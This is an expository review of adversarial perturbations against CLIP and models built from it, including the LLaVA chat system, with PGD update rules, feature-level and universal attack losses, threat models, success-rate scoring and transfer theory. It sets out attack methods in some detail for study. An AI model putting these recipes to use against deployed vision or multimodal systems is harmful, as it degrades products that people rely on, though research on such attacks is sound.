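# Adversarial transferability between CLIP and the models built from it

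## CLIP, the models built from it, and how attacks on them are measured

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that match images with text. OpenAI published it in January 2021 and made trained weights public. Developers have since built its image network into classifiers, object detectors, segmentation models and chat systems that accept pictures. All of these can fail on adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for most people to notice that an attacker computes to make a model get an image wrong. A perturbation computed on one model often works on others too, which researchers call adversarial transferability. In practice, an attacker can compute a perturbation on CLIP's public weights and then try it on a product whose own weights are secret. It is harder to tell whether the product fails because it contains CLIP or would have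 failed anyway, and the answer depends first on what the product took from CLIP.

### Two encoders and a shared space

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Its text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. The text encoder is a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI trained image encoders of two designs. ResNets slide small filters over the picture, while Vision Transformers (ViTs) cut it into square patches and process the patches as a sequence. In the names ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which recur in the attack literature, "50" gives the network's depth, "B" its size, and "16" the patch width in pixels.

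Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs, and the training task was to predict which caption belongs to which image. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, write out the loss, which for a batch of *b* pairs comes to

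$$-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_j^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{b}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_k^t)/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_j^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{b}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_k^x,z_j^t)/\tau)}\right]$$

Here $z_j^x$ and $z_j^t$ are the image and text vectors of pair *j*, and τ is a temperature that training adjusts along with the weights. The function sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. The first fraction approaches 1 when image *j* is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second does the same when caption *j* is much closer to its own image than to the other images. Minimising the loss moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs farther apart.

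A trained CLIP model can classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. CLIP predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. For retrieval, CLIP uses the same similarity measure to rank captions against an image, or images against a caption. Both tasks depend on the image vector, so an attacker who can move it away from the matching text causes errors in both.

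### What a derivative keeps

A derivative of CLIP is a model that contains CLIP's trained weights or was made by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new data. Derivatives differ considerably in how much of the original they retain.

The form of reuse that takes the least compute keeps the image encoder frozen and trains only a new final layer, called a head, on its output. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, did this by fitting linear classifiers to CLIP's frozen features. The resulting model contains an exact copy of the publicly available encoder, so only the head is private.

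A builder who wants more flexibility can add small trainable modules and leave the original weights unchanged. Adapters are short extra layers that transform the encoder's features. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) learns a correction *BA* to a weight matrix *W*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which are thin matrices with far fewer entries than *W*. CoOp works on the text side, replacing the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from examples. A CoOp classifier uses exactly the same image encoder as CLIP, so under an attack on the image the two differ only in the text vectors they compare with the encoder's output.

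Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but the builder partly controls how far the weights move and has a reason to keep the movement small. *DenseCLIP* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned CLIP for semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class. With the default training settings, a CLIP ResNet-50 reached only 21.9% mIoU on the ADE20K dataset, 15.6 points below the same network pre-trained on ImageNet labels. (Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes.) Plain fine-tuning reached 39.6% after the team changed the optimiser and set the image encoder's learning rate to a tenth of the rate for the other parts, to preserve the pre-trained weights. A low learning rate does not measure how far the weights moved, but the result suggests that a builder who wants CLIP's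 accuracy has to keep the weights fairly close to CLIP's.

Segmentation and object detection, where a model draws a box around each object and names it, belong to dense prediction: tasks that label regions or pixels. CLIP's single vector per picture is a poor fit for them. The remedy in DenseCLIP starts from outputs that CLIP normally throws away. In the ResNet version, the last stage of the image encoder produces a grid of features. CLIP averages the grid into one global feature, passes the global feature and the grid together through an attention layer, and keeps only the global output. Rao and colleagues noticed that the grid outputs still retain the spatial layout and, having gone through the same layer, should line up with text in much the same way. They compute

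$$s=\hat z\,\hat t^{\top}$$

where $\hat z$ holds the grid vectors and $\hat t$ the text vectors of the *K* class names, all scaled to length 1. The result has one score for each location and class, a coarse map of where each class seems to be. DenseCLIP attaches this map to the image features that go on to the detector or segmentation decoder, and during training it also compares the map directly with the true labels. A small extra Transformer adjusts the text vectors to the picture at hand. The text encoder stays frozen while the image encoder trains.

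*ZegCLIP* (2022) describes a different segmentation method, meant to work on classes that had no labels in training. Earlier systems proposed regions and then ran CLIP on a crop of each, which required two image encoders. ZegCLIP uses one, with a light decoder that produces the regions by comparing text vectors with CLIP's vectors for individual patches. The supplement to the conference version, *ZegCLIP* (2023), describes a baseline with either a fixed or a fine-tuned image encoder and reports that the baseline overfits to the classes seen in training. The final model keeps CLIP's weights fixed and inserts learnable prompt tokens (extra input vectors) at each layer of the image encoder.

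In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attack ZegCLIP and DenseCLIP and describe both as fine-tuned from CLIP. However, ZegCLIP keeps CLIP's weights unchanged, whereas DenseCLIP changes those of the image encoder. The two models also perform different tasks and, in that study, use different image encoders (ViT-B/16 for ZegCLIP and ResNet-50 for DenseCLIP). If a perturbation transfers better to one model than to the other, any of these differences could be the cause.

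CLIP's image encoder can also provide visual input to a language model. LLaVA, an openly released chat system that accepts pictures, connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model through a small trained connector. The connector converts the encoder's patch features into vectors that the language model processes alongside the words of the user's question. The language model is not part of CLIP, but all its information about the picture comes through CLIP's encoder, so a perturbation that distorts the encoder's features also distorts the language model's input.

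### Separately trained models

Several well-known models use CLIP's method, or a close variant of it, but not its weights. Google's SigLIP replaces the loss above with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each image-text pair as matching or not, independently of the other pairs in the batch. Meta's MetaCLIP keeps CLIP's training objective but rebuilds the data selection. CLIPA shortens the token sequences that the encoders process. These are separately trained CLIP models, not derivatives, but the literature does not always make this distinction. Huang and colleagues treat CLIP as a technique and study "CLIP and its variants" together, which suits their aim of finding perturbations that work on as many encoders as possible. Studying inheritance requires a clear distinction. A perturbation that transfers from OpenAI's CLIP to LLaVA may succeed because both contain the same weights, while one that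 transfers to SigLIP must succeed for another reason, such as similar data or a similar objective.

### Computing a perturbation

Let *x* be a clean image with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ the perturbation, so that the attacked image is $x'=x+\delta$. The attacker accepts a limit on δ, the budget ε:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The norm on the left is the largest change to any single value. Limiting it caps the change to each pixel separately but lets the attacker change all of them at once. A budget of 8/255 allows every red, green and blue value to move by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses 8/255, as do Liu and colleagues in their main comparison. Huang and colleagues allow 12/255. Success rates from studies with different budgets are not directly comparable, even on the same model.

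Most of these attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), an algorithm that Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its update rule as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t}J(\theta,x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, *y* for the correct label, *J* for the loss and α for the step size. The procedure runs as follows.

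1. Begin at the clean image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Run the current image through the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The weights do not change.
4. Discard the size of each entry in the gradient, keep its sign, and move each pixel value by α in that direction, which raises the loss.
5. Project (the operator Π): pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge.
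6. Return to step 2 until the set number of iterations is over.

The projection can also keep every pixel within the valid range for an image, as *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes. With the settings of Liu and colleagues (a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and ten iterations), a pixel of value 100 whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single large step instead of many small ones.

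Some studies vary this recipe. Hu and colleagues pass the gradient to AdamW, an optimiser better known for training networks, run it for 250 iterations and randomly resize the image as they go.

### Choosing what to maximise

PGD works with any loss that has a gradient, and the choice of loss separates the attacks on CLIP more than the optimiser does. An output-level loss measures the error in a model's final prediction for its task. For a detector, that means wrong boxes and wrong class names. The attacker needs a complete model for the task, and usually the correct labels too. A feature-level loss is defined on an encoder's internal representations and needs neither. In its plainest form the attacker minimises

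$$\mathrm{sim}\left(f_I(x+\delta),f_I(x)\right)$$

where $f_I$ is the image encoder, so that the vector of the perturbed image points away from the vector of the clean one. The random start matters here. At δ = 0 the two vectors coincide, their similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero, so an attack that began at the clean image would never leave it.

Hu and colleagues argue that output-level attacks depend on the loss of one task and so may transfer poorly to others, while many different models use CLIP's intermediate features. If they are right, attacks on these shared features should transfer better. Settling this requires experiments on models derived from CLIP for several tasks.

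Both losses so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong result counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker aims for a particular wrong result. Against CLIP, the attacker can write a sentence and maximise the similarity between its text vector and the perturbed image's vector, so that a picture of a street matches "a bowl of fruit". Targeted attacks are usually harder because most wrong results no longer count as success.

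An attacker must also decide how many images a perturbation should serve. Per-image perturbations fit one picture each, and the attacker runs the whole optimisation again for the next. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern for every picture. To find it, Huang and colleagues minimise the same kind of similarity on average over a dataset,

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathbb{D}'}\,\mathrm{sim}\left(f_I(x+\delta),f_I(x)\right)$$

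and afterwards add δ to images that played no part in the search. The computation is expensive once and then free, but the pattern cannot exploit the details of any single image.

CLIP takes text as well as images, so some attacks on it alter both the caption and the image. Liu and colleagues alter only the image, because DenseCLIP and similar derivatives take only an image when they run. The attacks here change only a model's input, unlike backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model's weights.

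### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and gradients of the target model, the model that the perturbed image is meant to fool, and can apply PGD directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. They can either send the target many queries and learn from its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model to which they have full access, and rely on transfer. Huang and colleagues consider transfer more practical because it avoids a long series of costly and suspicious queries.

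"Black-box" covers very different situations. In the threat model of Hu and colleagues, the attacker can neither query the target nor obtain its parameters, but knows the surrogate thoroughly, and the two may share modules. Suppose the target is a frozen CLIP encoder with a new head, and the attacker has downloaded the same version of CLIP. The attacker can then compute exact gradients through nearly the whole target, lacking only the last layer. This attack meets the definition of black-box, but the label somewhat understates the attacker's access. The attacker is worse off if the builder has fine-tuned the encoder, because the target's weights then differ from the public ones. An attacker who does not know which encoder the target contains, or whether it contains CLIP at all, is in a still weaker position and has to work from related public models. This is the situation with a commercial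 system whose maker has not disclosed its components.

### Scoring an attack

Each task has its own score. For image-to-text retrieval on CLIP, Liu and colleagues report Recall@1, the percentage of images for which the correct text comes first in the ranking. For detection they report mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding objects, naming them and placing the boxes accurately, and for segmentation mIoU. To put all three on one scale they define the attack success rate (ASR) as the relative fall:

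$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

In one test, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on DenseCLIP and gave the perturbed images to the original CLIP. Recall@1 fell from 46.24 to 42.08, a loss of 4.16 points. The ASR is therefore 4.16 / 46.24, or 9.0%, a net loss of about one in eleven of CLIP's correct retrievals. Hu and colleagues instead divide the attacked score by the clean score, which gives 1 minus the ASR, or 0.91 here. An ASR this low needs a control, because random noise of the same size may also lower CLIP's recall. Liu and colleagues' published comparison has no row for random noise, so some of the 9.0% may have nothing to do with DenseCLIP's gradients.

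Equal ASRs on different tasks can reflect different amounts of harm because the scores count errors differently. Recall@1 treats a correct caption that slips from first place to second as a complete failure. The standard mAP on the COCO dataset averages over stricter and looser requirements for box position. A perturbation could halve it by hiding half of the objects, or by shifting every box slightly while the detector still finds and names everything. The ASR is 50% in both cases, but for a car that brakes for pedestrians, missing them is much more dangerous than slightly misplacing their boxes.

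The relative loss also depends on the clean score, which is its denominator. A loss of 4.16 points is 9.0% of CLIP's recall but would be 17.3% of the 24.0 mAP that Liu and colleagues measured on their DenseCLIP detector before any attack. That 24.0 is puzzlingly low, because Rao and colleagues reported an average precision of 40.2 for boxes with the same detection framework, Mask R-CNN, and the same ResNet-50 encoder. The same loss would be 10.3% of their score.

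The accuracy a classifier would get by guessing also limits ASR. A two-way classifier that falls from 90% to 50% accuracy has become useless, but its ASR is only 44%. A thousand-class classifier that falls from 90% to chance is equally useless, and its ASR is nearly 100%.

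## Why a perturbation made on one model can work on another

A perturbation computed on CLIP transfers to another model only if the pixel changes that harm CLIP also harm that model. A short calculation gives the condition for this and helps distinguish between properties that a model built from CLIP inherits and those that any similar model would share.

### The first-order account

For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes almost linearly with the pixels:

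$$\ell_T(x+\delta)\approx \ell_T(x)+\delta\cdot g_T$$

Here $g_T$ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels of *x*. The dot product multiplies each pixel change by the target's sensitivity to that pixel and adds up the results. The attacker wants this sum to be large but knows only the surrogate's gradient, $g_S$. Under a budget ε, the best single step against the surrogate is $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_S)$, which moves every value by the full budget. Its gain on the target is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_S)\cdot g_T$.

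An image with four pixel values is enough to show the effect:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | |
| Sign step, in units of ε | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Target gradient | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | |
| Gain on the target, in units of ε | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The step gains 7ε on the surrogate but only 1ε on the target. A white-box attacker would use the signs of the target's own gradient and gain 5ε, so the transferred step achieves a fifth of the possible gain. The two gradients disagree in sign on half of the values. The gain on the target is still positive because the target is most sensitive to the first value, where the signs agree.

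Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this account for attacks in general. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ instead of its largest entry, the transferred share of the white-box gain equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which they call gradient alignment. In the example the cosine is 0.39, but the share under the sign step is only 0.20 because that step ignores the size of each gradient entry. They also conclude that, at any given alignment, an attack does more damage to a target with larger gradients, and that perturbations transfer poorly from a surrogate whose loss surface would change a lot after retraining on fresh data.

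Even weak alignment can be useful because images have so many pixel values. A 224 by 224 image in three colours has 150,528 of them. Suppose the target is equally sensitive to all of them and the surrogate's gradient has the right sign for just 51%. The sign step then achieves 2% of the white-box gain. Random signs would gain nothing on average, with a typical deviation of about 0.26%. The transferred step's gain is nearly eight times that deviation, although the two gradients are almost perpendicular.

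Demontis and colleagues tested whether gradient alignment explains transfer, using classifiers that told handwritten eights from nines. They trained the surrogate and target on separate sets of 5,900 images. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had more similar perturbations, and their transferred attacks came closer to doing as much damage as white-box attacks. A second test, on Android malware, showed the same pattern. Most of the classifiers were simple, such as support vector machines and networks with two hidden layers, and none shared weights with another. The tests therefore support alignment as an explanation of transfer but do not show where the alignment comes from. An attacker cannot measure alignment with a true black-box target, because that requires the target's gradient.

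### A new head on a changed encoder

For a derivative of CLIP, much of the alignment comes from the shared encoder. Let *A* be the matrix of slopes of CLIP's image encoder at *x*, with one entry for the response of each feature to each pixel, and let $\tilde A$ be the same matrix for the derivative's encoder. Let *u* be the gradient of the derivative's loss with respect to its features, which depends on the new head and the correct label. By the chain rule $g_T=\tilde A^{\top}u$, so the gain on the derivative is

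$$\delta\cdot g_T = u\cdot(A\delta)+u\cdot\big((\tilde A-A)\delta\big)$$

$A\delta$ is the shift that the perturbation causes in CLIP's own features, and the attacker can compute it from public weights. If the encoder is frozen, $\tilde A=A$ and the second term is zero. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the second term is usually small, though a deep network can amplify small weight changes from layer to layer. The attacker also chose $\delta$ to exploit $A$, not the difference between the two matrices, so there is no particular reason to expect the second term to help or hinder the attack.

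The effect of the shift on a model's output depends on the head. For example, a shift of (0.3, −0.1) in two features does not change the output of a head with *u* = (1, 3), because the two contributions cancel, but it raises the output of a head with *u* = (4, −2) by 1.4. CLIP's zero-shot classifier uses cosine similarity, so a shift that only makes the image vector longer has no effect on it. This is partly why Hu and colleagues attack the direction of CLIP's features and not their length. A linear classifier fitted to unnormalized features could respond to changes in both.

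An output-level attack on another task shifts the features in the direction that hurts that task's head, but the derivative's *u* may point in a different direction. A feature-level attack instead relies on a large shift having some component that the unknown head uses.

In a chat system, the language model takes the place of the head and can ignore much of the encoder's output. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, say that to transfer to such a system, a perturbation must change the features of the target's own encoder, and the change must then survive the connector and the language model. They compared the image regions that CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder weighted most heavily with those that LLaVA used while generating text. The top fifths of the two maps had an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.112, about the 0.111 expected by chance, even though LLaVA's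 visual input comes from a CLIP encoder. Attention maps measure only indirectly what a model relies on, but these results suggest that a perturbation can shift many of CLIP's patch features without changing the ones that determine the answer.

### Where the linear account fails

As Demontis and colleagues point out, the approximation holds for small perturbations, and for larger ones only if the loss has little curvature. Neither condition is safe to assume at the budgets common in attacks on CLIP. Even if two models' gradients agree at the clean image, they may disagree at the tenth step of PGD, because by then the attack has moved to a point chosen only for its effect on the surrogate. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes this as overfitting to the surrogate and reports that it occurs even when the target is a fine-tuned version of the surrogate.

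The account can also underestimate transfer, because it implies that no transferred step can beat a white-box step of the same size. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on one set of handwritten digits, fine-tuned it on another, and attacked the fine-tuned model with the single-step fast gradient sign method. At a budget equivalent to about 16/255, perturbations computed on the parent reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy more than perturbations computed on the fine-tuned model itself. With a step that large, the gradient at the starting point is no longer a reliable guide to the best perturbation.

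Part of the argument for derivative models holds without linearity. Suppose a perturbation moves CLIP's image vector by a distance *D*, and fine-tuning has moved the vector of any given image by at most η. By the triangle inequality, the same perturbation moves the derivative's vector by at least *D* − 2η. If *D* is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the derivative's vector moves by at least 0.6, however many steps the attacker took. This bound requires η to cover perturbed images as well as clean ones, and fine-tuning on clean images gives the builder no direct control over how far the vectors of perturbed images move.

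Experiments with encoders other than CLIP are consistent with the idea that large shifts carry over. Zheng and colleagues fully fine-tuned each of three Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The further a perturbation turned the parent's features away from their directions on the clean image, the more often it fooled the fine-tuned model. The best layers to attack ranged from the first few in one model to the last two in another, so knowing that a target is a derivative is not enough to tell an attacker which layers to attack.

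### What formal bounds guarantee

A large shift in the features does not prove that the prediction changes, but a small enough shift does prove that it stays the same. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked this out for a linear head on an encoder *f*. Let $s_j$ be the head's score for class *j*, $w_j$ its weight vector for that class, and *y* the class it predicts on the clean image. The prediction cannot change if

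$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\min_{j\ne y}\frac{s_y-s_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

The numerator is the lead of the winning class, and the denominator limits how fast a shift in the features can reduce that lead. CLIP's zero-shot classifier fits this form exactly, with *f* as the image vector scaled to length 1 and the text vectors as weights. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 with the only alternative, "a photo of a cat", and that the two text vectors are 0.45 apart. The right-hand side is then 0.05 / 0.45, or 0.11, so a perturbation that turns the image vector by less than about 6 degrees cannot change the answer. A feature-level attack is designed to turn the vector much further than that, and the theorem gives no guarantee for larger turns.

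A companion theorem limits the average rise in loss. For the usual classification loss, the rise is at most twice the length of the head's longest weight vector, multiplied by the average of the largest feature shift an attacker can cause in each image. Keeping the head's weights small therefore limits the damage. In one of their tests, Nern and colleagues fitted heads for CIFAR-10 to an encoder trained to resist attacks. The loss rose by 0.74 under attack, while the limit calculated from their figures is 8.6. When they penalised large weights, the rise fell to 0.46. The condition for single images was also conservative, as it covered 13.4% of the test images while 42.2% withstood the attack. Both theorems need the largest possible feature shift, but an attack algorithm may not find it, so the measured value may be too low.

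The assumptions hold for linear classifiers on a frozen CLIP encoder and for CoOp, which changes only the text vectors, but not for nonlinear decoders such as the language model in LLaVA. For a fully fine-tuned encoder, the inequality still applies if *f* is the new encoder, but measuring public CLIP no longer gives its left-hand side. Fine-tuning can change that quantity a lot. In the same CIFAR-10 test, accuracy under attack was 42.2% with the encoder frozen and 3.9% after full fine-tuning, and the average feature shift grew from 0.98 to 8.93. With a parent trained on ImageNet instead, full fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 38.4%. These were white-box attacks on the derivatives, so they show how fine-tuning changes robustness but not how well perturbations made on the parent would transfer.

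All of these are upper limits on harm, but proving that a derivative must inherit a weakness would require a lower limit, and the known result of that kind is narrow. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) studies a small network, data made by combining a few hidden components, and a new head trained on clean examples. It proves that an encoder can be optimal for ordinary pre-training and still leave the best head highly vulnerable to attack. As with CLIP and its frozen derivatives, pre-training uses clean data and the encoder is the same in both stages. But the data model is far simpler than photographs with captions, and the proof shows only that such an encoder exists, not that training would find it.

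### Patterns in the training data

Separately trained models share no weights, yet perturbations often transfer between them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the data. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker's small changes to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using every useful feature, including ones that people cannot see. On this view, two classifiers trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features makes both misclassify the image.

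Their main experiment used images that looked mislabelled. They perturbed each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, chosen by a fixed rule (all images of one class might go to the same other class), and then labelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images reached 43.7% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images with their true labels, where guessing gives 10%. Relying on the visible content of the training images would have led to wrong answers on the test, so the classifier must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it recognise real cats.

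Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on such a dataset, made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by perturbations made on the ResNet-50. This is what the hypothesis predicts, although five designs are a small sample.

Applying the idea to CLIP takes some interpretation, because CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels. A useful feature would be one that helps match an image to its text. The hypothesis then predicts transfer between OpenAI's CLIP and separately trained CLIP models, because their training images and captions are similar. It also predicts transfer to derivatives, which start with the weights that detect those features and keep the features unless fine-tuning removes them. A successful attack on a derivative is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the derivative inherited a weakness from CLIP. It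 is more informative to compare the attack's success on the derivative with its success on a similar model that learned from similar data but took no weights from CLIP.

Zhang, Song and colleagues made this kind of comparison with digits. At the largest perturbation budget, a target trained separately from the surrogate kept more than 80% accuracy under attack. Accuracy was 70.6% when the surrogate and target had both started from a third model, and 17.5% when the target was a fine-tuned copy of the surrogate. Shared weights clearly mattered in this experiment, but the gap may be unusually wide because the target's training set had only 74 images, and fine-tuning on so few probably left it close to the model it started from.

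Perturbations that transfer well would count against the hypothesis as an explanation of transfer if a new classifier trained on them learned nothing about normal images. Preetum Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues discuss, built perturbations from which a classifier learns nothing, but they also fail to transfer. They show that not every adversarial example depends on non-robust features, but they don't contradict the explanation of transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It reports that perturbations computed on classifiers trained to resist attack transfer better than those from ordinary classifiers, up to a certain level of resistance. Resistant classifiers rely less on non-robust features, so if those features fully explained transfer, these classifiers should be poor surrogates. Some of what transfers must therefore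 involve features that are harder to disturb.

### One perturbation against two models

To make a perturbation work on both CLIP and a model built from it, an attacker can add the two models' losses and follow the gradient of the sum, but the two gradients may conflict. Suppose that for three pixel values the gradient of CLIP's loss is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) and the gradient of the other model's task loss is (−1, −2, 3). They sum to (−0.9, −2.2, 3.1), so the sign step is (−1, −1, +1) times ε. This step raises the task loss by 6ε, the maximum possible, and CLIP's loss by 0.2ε out of a possible 0.4ε.

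The models' gradients have opposite signs only at the first value, where the task gradient determines the sign of the sum because it is ten times larger. That size may mean little, since multiplying a loss by ten doesn't change the model, its weaknesses, or a sign step taken on that loss alone. But when losses are summed, it gives that loss ten times the influence over every pixel where the gradients have opposite signs.

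Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm removes this dependence on units. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is also the most that its loss can gain from a step of size ε = 1. The norms here are 0.4 and 6, and the rescaled gradients add up to about (0.08, −0.83, 0.75). The first sign flips, so the new step is (+1, −1, +1) times ε. It raises CLIP's loss by 0.4ε, the most possible, and the task loss by 4ε out of a possible 6ε.

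To first order, this step maximises the sum of the two shares, which rises from 1.5 to about 1.67. CLIP's share rises while the task's falls, because no change to the first value can increase both losses. Maximising the sum doesn't guarantee an even split. If the rescaled gradients are nearly opposite, any increase in one loss reduces the other by almost as much. The norms also change as the image changes, so the attacker has to recompute them at every step.

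## Attacks on classifiers fine-tuned from a known encoder

Balancing two gradients requires access to both models. An attacker who has downloaded a public encoder but has no access to the classifier fine-tuned from it can compute only the encoder's gradient. Several groups have measured how often such an attacker succeeds, mostly with encoders other than CLIP.

### Universal perturbations computed on the parent

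According to Zheng and colleagues, the first attack designed for this situation was that of Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*. It looks for one universal perturbation that makes an early layer of the parent respond as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\|f^{k}(x+\delta)\big\|_2$$

Here $f^k$ is the output of layer *k*, and the average runs over images from the parent's training data. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which most tasks need, so fine-tuning is unlikely to remove these responses. Ban and Dong tested the method on ten downstream tasks and reported much higher success rates than earlier attacks.

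The attack's strength depends heavily on the parent. Zheng and colleagues retested it on classifiers fully fine-tuned from three Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet in different ways: MAE by filling in hidden patches of a picture, DINO by giving similar features to different views of the same picture, and AugReg by ordinary classification with labels. The classifiers misclassified 94.7% of the perturbed images when the parent was MAE, but only 34.4% with AugReg and 23.0% with DINO. Those rates include images the classifiers get wrong without any attack, which was about 12% for DINO, so the perturbation added only about 11 points there.

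Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, removed the need for the parent's training images. Their attack, AdvEncoder, trains a generator network that turns one fixed noise vector into one perturbation for all images. The generator learns to minimise

$$\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i'),f(x_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i'),f(x_j))/\tau)}\;-\;5\,\|H(x_i')-H(x_i)\|_2\;+\;\|x_i'-x_i\|_2$$

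The first term falls when the perturbed image's features move away from those of its clean version and towards those of other images. The filter *H* keeps only fine texture and sharp edges, so the second term rewards changes to that detail, on the theory that networks rely heavily on texture. The third term penalises the overall size of the change.

Zhou and colleagues attacked classifiers built on ResNet-18 encoders, which were trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet using fourteen methods. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, the success rate averaged about 79% for the CIFAR-10 encoders and 74% for the ImageNet ones. A second version of the attack, which pastes a visible patch over 3% of the image, averaged over 90%. The paper gives no formula for its success rate. The rate can't be the share of images misclassified, because some rival attacks score below 10% on classifiers that misclassify about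 a third of clean images. These figures are therefore not comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues.

On six of the ImageNet encoders, AdvEncoder's perturbation averaged 56%, while the three variants of Ban and Dong's attack averaged between 32% and 42%. The variant with added noise ranked second of the three, although *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), which proposes a fine-tuning defence, calls it the most potent.

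Most of these classifiers are a frozen encoder with a new linear layer, but Zhou and colleagues also fully fine-tuned encoders from one method, MoCo v2+, on four datasets and found that the attack still worked well.

### Downstream Transfer Attack

Zheng and colleagues' Downstream Transfer Attack computes a new perturbation for each image. The attacker needs the parent encoder's weights and the image, but not the classifier's weights or any details of the fine-tuning.

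The loss compares clean and perturbed features token by token. A token is the vector that a Vision Transformer keeps for one patch of the image, and the base-size model has 197 of them at every layer, with 768 numbers each. At layer *k* the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{k}(x,x')=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^{k}(x)_t,\,f^{k}(x')_t\big)$$

where *T* is the set of tokens, and the attacker minimises it. If a perturbation turns half of the tokens by 90 degrees and leaves the rest alone, the loss falls from 1 to 0.5. Zheng and colleagues average over tokens because joining them all into one vector of 151,296 numbers would make the similarities between different images nearly equal. In their tests the averaged version was slightly better in most cases, so this choice matters less than the choice of layer.

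The layers whose features turned furthest were 1 to 3 in MAE, 7 to 9 in DINO, and 11 and 12 in AugReg. Finding them by attacking every layer separately would be slow, so the method takes a shortcut:

1. Start at a random point within the budget and take three large steps against the first layer.
2. If the average similarity at that layer is now below 0.25, keep the result and stop.
3. Otherwise start again and attack the middle and deep layers together for 20 steps, minimising the sum of their losses. In a twelve-layer model these are layers 4 to 12.
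4. Rank those layers by the similarity reached and select the four lowest.
5. Start once more and attack only those four.

The ranking is useful only if the layers that turn furthest in the parent are also the best ones to attack in the classifier. This was broadly true on CIFAR-10, but the match was weaker across all ten datasets. In AugReg, the best single layers to attack were in the middle of the network, not the last two.

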